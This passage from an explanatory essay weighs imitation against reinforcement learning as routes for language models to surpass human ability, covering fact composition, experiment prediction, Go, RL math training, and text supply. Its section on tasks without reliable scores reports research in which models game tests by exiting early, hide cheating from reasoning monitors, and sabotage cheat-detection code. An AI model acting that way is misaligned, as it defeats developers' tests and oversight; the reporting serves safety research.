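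Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the imitator beats both writers. Suppose one writer gets 90% right in every field and writes 90% of the answers, while the other gets 30% right in every field. The formula again gives 0.48, but the imitator scores 84%, below the better writer's 90%. The imitator can beat both only if each writer is better than the other in some fields.

A low temperature can improve the result further. If the chemist and the historian are each consistent, always answering a given question the same way, a model that picks the more likely answer will follow the chemist on chemistry and the historian on history, and get 90% in both instead of 84%.

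Abreu and colleagues tested this route by dividing their fictional facts into 5,000 topics and having each writer know some of them. Each writer knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, depending on the experiment. The researchers also varied how closely writers kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, a writer mentioned every fact that came up on a topic they knew perfectly and a fifth of those that came up on a topic they knew nothing about. At the strictest, writers never wrote about unfamiliar topics. The model's accuracy rose as the writers became stricter, and with enough writers it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

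On the real web, the condition probably holds better for some subjects than others. Few people who know nothing about organic chemistry write about it, but plenty of people without medical training write about diets and back pain. On those subjects, a model has to rely more on signs of expertise in the text, such as the style of a medical journal.

### Combining facts that nobody held together

In the third case, no writer could answer the question. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. He suggested that fish oil might help these patients, a connection that appeared in none of the papers. A language model is trained on far more papers than any scientist reads, so it could in principle find many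 such connections.

Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version. One simulated writer might know who founded a fictional company, and another where that founder was born. The model had to name the founder's birthplace, given only the company, without first writing the founder's name. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two linked facts. The model had 1 billion weights. Its training text included 80,000 two-hop facts that individual writers did know, to teach it the form of the question.

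The model learned nearly all the single facts. On two-hop questions that no writer could answer, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were most common. Expressing the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60%.

Writing the step down splits one hard question into two easy ones. Once the model has written the founder's name, it only has to recall where that person was born, which some writer knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces the third route to the second.

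Later experiments confirm that models struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had been taught, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a stricter test in which the linking entity never appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen also designed a network that could answer nearly all of them when trained only on the answers, but when it was trained on every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

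Extending ordinary pretraining helps only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those birth years. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Even among models with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of pretraining, only the standard transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

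Large finished models do better, but they still often fail to combine facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with written reasoning turned off. It used only questions for which the model knew each separate fact. The models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the two facts, they were right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its training included a lot of reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the improvement to imitation.

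A model that has read both halves of a discovery is therefore unlikely to connect them unless something leads it to write down the first half. A model can learn to write out steps from the many worked explanations in human text, but it still has to choose which of millions of facts to put together. Abreu and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty because each question specifies the two links to follow. They also say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do.

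### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence from real text comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the original. A model's choice was the version on which it had lower perplexity.

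Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. Base models did better than their own chat versions, so the ability came from pretraining, not later training.

The abstracts might have been in the models' training data, but the researchers found no sign of this. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in some form before training ended. They also did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must have used the background and methods too.

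The same group then addressed any remaining doubt about memorization. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch, using only neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and a version with 774 million weights beat them. Neither model had chat fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so this is the clearest case of pure imitation outperforming experts on real text.

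The models probably beat the experts without reasoning much about the brain. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained the same kinds of model on the papers with every character in reverse order. These models predicted results at least as well as the ones trained on normal text. The items that were hard for models were also mostly different from those that were hard for people. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that the models find predictive patterns in any sufficiently structured text, whether or not a person could read it. Some of these patterns may be hints that scientists leave because they write the background of an abstract after they know the result. The experts had the same hints, but a model trained on thousands of abstracts may be better at noticing them.

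The models beat scientists who had to guess the results, but they did not beat the scientists who ran the experiments and wrote the abstracts, because those scientists already knew the results.

A group of experts is harder to beat than a single expert. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87. If a model's advantage comes mainly from averaging many people's knowledge, it should be smaller against a group whose forecasts are already averaged.

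Pooling helps less when the experts share a bias. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two AI research ideas had worked better in tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it picked the winner 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts. Complicated mathematics often misled the experts into choosing an idea that didn't work. The model had learned from recorded results rather than experts' opinions, so it wasn't trained to copy this preference.

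That difference is only seven correct answers out of 45 pairs, but the system got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance before the extra training. It was already a finished chat model, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imitation the way the experiments with small neuroscience models do.

Models have less of an advantage when they have to produce the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions offered a list of outcomes, while others asked for a description or a number. Finished models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models generally did worst when they had to give a number.

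The experts were also much better at recognizing which results they could predict. They got about 5% right when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy. The models got about 20% right regardless of their stated confidence. But on BrainBench, the models were more often right when the two versions differed more in perplexity. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

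## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

Sampling an imitator at a low temperature removes mistakes that people don't share, but it favors answers that many people would give. Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward an answer that hardly anyone would give, as long as it works. Chat models have usually been trained both ways, so it is hard to separate the effects of imitation from those of RL. This is easier in games, where researchers have trained similar networks each way and compared the results.

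### Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's first AlphaGo began with a network that learned to predict people's moves from about 30 million Go positions. The developers then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitator, without either network searching ahead through possible moves.

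Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started from random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Before each move, a search program explored likely continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network would have picked by itself. Training then reduced this loss, apart from a small term that kept the weights from growing too large:

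$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the result the network predicted, $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search spent on move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability the network gave that move. The second part is the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by copying, but it copied the moves its own network chose with the help of search. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better choices to copy.

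For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted about 54% of professional players' moves, while the self-taught network predicted about 49%. Although the self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves, it became the stronger player within a day of training when both used search. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

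*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II. AlphaStar was first trained to imitate 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%, and then a smaller set of wins by much stronger players. With imitation alone, it reached a rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, the final agents had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8% of players.

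AlphaStar needed imitation because agents that learned without human games played very badly. Reinforcement learning therefore started from the imitator and penalized agents for moving too far from it. In Go, even two random players eventually produce a winner, which gives an untrained network something to learn from. Most uses of language give an untrained network much less to learn from; for example, it has practically no chance of writing a valid proof.

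### Learning from problems with checkable answers

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model at mathematics and has a large set of problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, typically at a temperature of about 1 so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a score of 1 or 0. Many developers then use a method called GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. In its basic form, it compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

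$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values. The updated model then tries new problems.

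If every attempt at a problem is wrong, all the attempts get the same score as their average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. Imitation therefore has to come first, and it has to make the model good enough to succeed some of the time. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* notes that, according to several sources, this kind of reinforcement learning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onward.

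Even when reinforcement learning works, it provides little information for the amount of computation. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time, yet the model may have written 10,000 tokens to get it. In pretraining, each of those tokens would have had its own correct answer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training this way than in pretraining. But that information is about which solutions work, and a collection of human text may not contain it.

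DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model V3, without any chat fine-tuning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The model learned to write much longer solutions and to recheck its own steps without being fine-tuned on demonstrations of this.

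R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam.

The same method worked less well on a smaller model, which gained more from imitating a stronger one. A Qwen base model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces.

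### What a model can do in a hundred tries

R1-Zero's base model already solved some AIME problems. Reinforcement learning might have taught it to solve new ones, or only made it more consistent on problems it could sometimes solve. To tell these apart, researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem with a fixed success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

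A model with a 2% success rate on a problem has about an 87% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts. Researchers score a whole test by averaging this chance over its problems.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, a base model has a 5% success rate on 80% of the problems in a test and can't solve the others. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% success rate on 60% of the problems and can't solve the rest:

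| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning makes a model far better at solving problems in one attempt, but the trained model can solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The base models caught up with the trained models and then passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

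The base models already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practiced it, mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more frequent and narrowed the range of solutions a model produced. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems the student model could solve.

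A high score over many attempts can be partly due to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they looked at. They also found the pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

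*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different result by having another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. With this check, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large numbers of attempts. So some of the base models' apparent advantage comes from wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right number, though it's unclear how much.

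### Getting similar results without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability:

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

Low-temperature sampling applies a power to the probabilities of one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "First" and then split evenly among six continuations, while 40% begin with "Let" and all continue the same way. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling chooses "First" 69% of the time, because only the probability of the opening word affects that choice. Sampling whole answers chooses "Let" 73% of the time, because the answer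 that begins with "Let" is four times as likely as any other. Sampling whole answers avoids rejecting a right answer because its versions start with different words, although it can still favor a wrong answer that has only one wording.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so their method writes one, rewrites it from a random point, and decides whether to keep the change by comparing the two probabilities. It repeats this many times, which takes several times as much computation as writing a single answer. There is no training and no answer key. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba built for mathematics:

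| Method | Competition math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sampling whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Lowering the temperature alone gave about two thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave in mathematics. Whole-answer sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training hadn't covered.

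However, this model is unusually easy to improve. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained it with random rewards, and its score on competition math rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random rewards can't have taught it any mathematics, so they probably made it use an effective style of reasoning it had already learned in pretraining. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many studies of this question have used Qwen models, so they may overstate how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from bringing out abilities the model already had.

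In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain how making a rare behavior common can improve a model so much. Their model has to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most of its training examples give the answer almost immediately, and a few show the steps first. In a simplified version, suppose 1% of a model's answers are long and always right, while the others are guesses that are right half the time. Retraining the model on only its right answers doubles the odds of a long answer. After ten rounds, about 91% of its answers are long, and its accuracy has risen from about 50% to 96%.

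The model could already produce every step before reinforcement learning began. But Tsilivis and colleagues show that imitation alone would need an extreme amount of data or computation to reach the same result, because most answers in the text the model imitates are short.

### Evidence of new abilities

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA suggest that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its single-attempt score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed on every attempt, while the trained model solved nearly all of those puzzles.

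The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already good, performance over many attempts stayed flat or fell, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The original model had also been fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning on a model trained only on human text. Failing many times doesn't prove that a model can never succeed. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time.

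Invented tasks give researchers better control over what a model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught them to a model one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model learned to solve these and could also handle longer chains than it had practiced. Practicing single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, which imitation does poorly.

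In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining had covered. On problems the model had already mastered, reinforcement learning improved only its consistency. When the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning increased the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, but it did little when they were much harder. This could explain much of the disagreement, because experiments will get different answers depending on how hard their problems are for the model.

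*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on examples changes a model's weights more than reinforcement learning does, including in the middle layers. It suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities while fine-tuning replaces old skills with new ones. The evidence for this explanation is preliminary, since freezing parts of the network to protect its knowledge helped on one difficult science test but hurt on others.

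The distinction between making a solution more frequent and creating an ability also becomes less useful as solutions get longer. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will write the whole proof once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts on average, far more than anyone could run. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will write the proof about 12% of the time. The training has only made good steps more frequent, but the model can now prove something it couldn't have proved in practice before.

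Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning trains a model to use extra computation well while it answers, even when it gets more than it had in training. They think that supervised fine-tuning and distillation are less suited to this. A model that can try an idea, detect that it has failed and try another can turn many weak attempts into one good answer, if it can identify the good one.

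### GPT-4o and o3

These experiments mostly use small models and short training runs. One of the most informative comparisons at the scale of a leading company is between OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and o3, from 2025. OpenAI says it trained its o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, meaning written reasoning. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage, so the loss can be used to measure what each model started with.

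*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, scores them at about 129 and 147. On this index, the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so a gain of 18 points would have taken them three years. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

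DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a similar comparison. They came from the same base model and were released less than a month apart. V3 scored about 133 and R1 about 140. The difference probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 had been fine-tuned partly on data from an early reasoning model.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all of o3's lead. OpenAI hasn't fully explained how it made the model, and AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that the reasoning training combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. o3 also does much more computation before it answers. The comparison therefore shows what post-training and longer reasoning can together add to a base model of a given quality.

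Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss, but GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The loss figures may be misleading, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during that period and measured the loss on a small amount of text.

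Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, avoids these problems by measuring the loss of public base models directly, with a correction for their different tokens. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted the formula

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $\ell$ is the base model's log-perplexity and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The constant $c$ is the improvement per year among models whose base versions predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best public models improved. The range of uncertainty runs from 35% to 75%.

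Pretraining and later methods therefore both seem to matter a lot. The 6.9 points also include gains from better fine-tuning data and distillation from stronger models, so they are an upper estimate of what reinforcement learning adds. It is unclear whether the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Human ability is not a general limit for chat models, since in 2026 they solved many problems on which the best mathematicians had failed for decades. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in the history of science. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

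In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying enough cases, so the model did more than search for them. It also did not need an enormous number of attempts. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000.

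These proofs are stronger evidence than the neuroscience experiments, because no one knew how to prove the theorems, whereas the scientists who wrote the abstracts already knew the results. The proofs show that human ability doesn't limit finished AI systems in mathematics. They also count against the argument that a system whose knowledge comes from human text can't go beyond that text, at least where it can check its ideas by reasoning.

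Some of the solutions seem to combine human ideas in ways people hadn't. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers in what Sauer called "deeply creative solutions" to two very different problems. The ideas came from human text, but the model had to find where they would be useful.

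We can't tell from this how much reinforcement learning contributed. Imitation could have supplied the trick, and practice on checkable problems could have taught the model to try unlikely ideas and abandon the ones that fail. Or a very good predictor of mathematical text might have found the connection without such practice. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Even complete records would show only how the finished model worked, not which stage of training taught it to work that way.

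The timing doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the mathematics results came after the sharp improvement in pretraining that Cotra and Denain measured from early 2026. Pachocki considers progress in pretraining the key to understanding advances in AI. Raschka also gives some credit to the harness, the software around a model that lets it apply its knowledge.

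A company could separate the effects of imitation and later training by giving the base version of one of these models the same problems, computation and proof checker. If the base model solved nearly as many problems, most of the ability would come from imitation. If it solved almost none, that would show later training was necessary but not that it was sufficient, because the same training might achieve little with a weaker base model, as it did with the 32-billion-weight Qwen.

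### Tasks without a quick, reliable score

Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and proof-checking software can verify each attempt quickly and reliably. Planning a company's next ten years is much less suited to it, since each attempt would take ten years, no one could repeat it under the same conditions, and luck would affect the result. Testing a new drug in people can also take years, and a failed attempt can hurt someone.

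Developers can use a simulation instead, but the model may learn habits that work only there. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything people can turn into a benchmark or training environment, but those benchmarks and environments still differ from the real world. Millidge thinks this future is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some improvement outside the tasks used in training. John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, says poor judgment and a limited ability to check their own work still hold models back.

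People or other models can also score the work. This extends the method to essays, advice and research plans, but as with RLHF, the judge's limited ability then brings back a form of the human limit.

The model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to please a small one and tracked what the true judge thought of its replies. The true score followed

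$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the true score rises until $d$ is about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 20. Meanwhile, the score from the small reward model keeps going up. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, delayed the decline.

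Automatic checks have weaknesses too. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe an OpenAI model that was learning to write software and found ways to pass its tests without doing the work. One was to make the program exit before all the tests had run, in a way the grading system counted as success. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When the researchers also penalized it for such thoughts, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

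Learning to cheat can also affect a model's character. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse elsewhere, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of the bad behavior elsewhere, though it still cheated. This resembles the experiments with insecure code, where the same behavior had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant.

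## Is the supply of human text a limit?

Reinforcement learning works best on a strong base model, and developers have usually made base models stronger by training larger networks on more text. But the supply of human text is limited, and if developers use up what is on the web, pretraining could stop producing stronger models even if imitation doesn't limit them to human ability.

### How much text is there?

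Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to work out when this would happen. They used Google's index as a guide to the size of the searchable web and put it at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. All of these figures are uncertain, and the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that allowed for this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens:

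| Source | Median estimate, in tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Searchable web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | not estimated |

The figure for the whole web includes pages that search engines can't reach. The researchers estimated it from the number of internet users and how much they post, which was between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone. For images and video, they calculated an equivalent number of text tokens.

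Much of this text is too low in quality to use. Villalobos and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research on filtering, that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They also assumed that repeating the text could help as much as having three to five times more of it. After both adjustments, the searchable web was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, so the median forecast was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

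These numbers come from a 2024 revision. The original 2022 version was more pessimistic, predicting that high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, would run out before 2026. Between the two versions, other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked sources, so the revision counts far more text as usable.

Progress has continued past the earlier deadline, and it is too soon to check the later one. Published training-set sizes roughly fit the predicted growth. The trend starts at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and reaches 24 trillion in 2025, the year Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest training sets are to the limit.

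Running out of human text also wouldn't halt pretraining suddenly. In the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss caused by finite text is about 0.094 nats per token at 10 trillion tokens and 0.033 at 400 trillion. Unlimited text beyond that point could therefore lower the loss by only another 0.033 nats. This estimate is rough because it extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. A small drop in average loss can also accompany a large gain in ability.

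### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to go through the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, to measure how quickly repetition loses its value. They fitted the formula

$$D' = U\left[1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

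where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $k$ is the number of passes through them, and $D'$ is the amount of entirely new text that would have helped as much. The constant $R$, about 15.4, sets how fast the benefit fades. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
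| 40 | 15.2 times |
| No limit | 16.4 times |

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. In one comparison, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. After about 40 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could increase the effective supply of text at most fivefold, because larger gains take so much computation.

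The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a large network can memorize text it sees too often and then predict new text worse. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues studied how low the loss can go when the text is fixed but computation is unlimited. The standard defense against overfitting is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training. They found that the best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual. With it, larger networks kept improving on the same text where they would otherwise have started to get worse.

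Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions helped further. Networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, so their average prediction is better than a typical network's. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining these methods could reach the same loss as the standard approach with about a fifth as much text.

Running a group of networks and averaging their predictions takes a lot of compute, but in one experiment a single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. Imitation helps with the shortage of human text here because the small network also learns from the group's predictions.

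These experiments used only 200 million tokens, about 1/30,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the savings would continue with more text, but that is a long way to extrapolate. If the prediction is roughly right, a developer with enough computing power can keep improving its models for some time after it runs out of new text.

### Rewritten text

Another option is to have a language model rewrite existing pages. The rewritten text contains the same facts, or at least it should, but a network that has read a fact in ten wordings can recall it more easily than one that has read the same sentence ten times. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this in its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2. It trained on encyclopedia text in three different ways and then asked short factual questions:

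| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten passes | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, ten passes | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions, one pass each | 28.9% |

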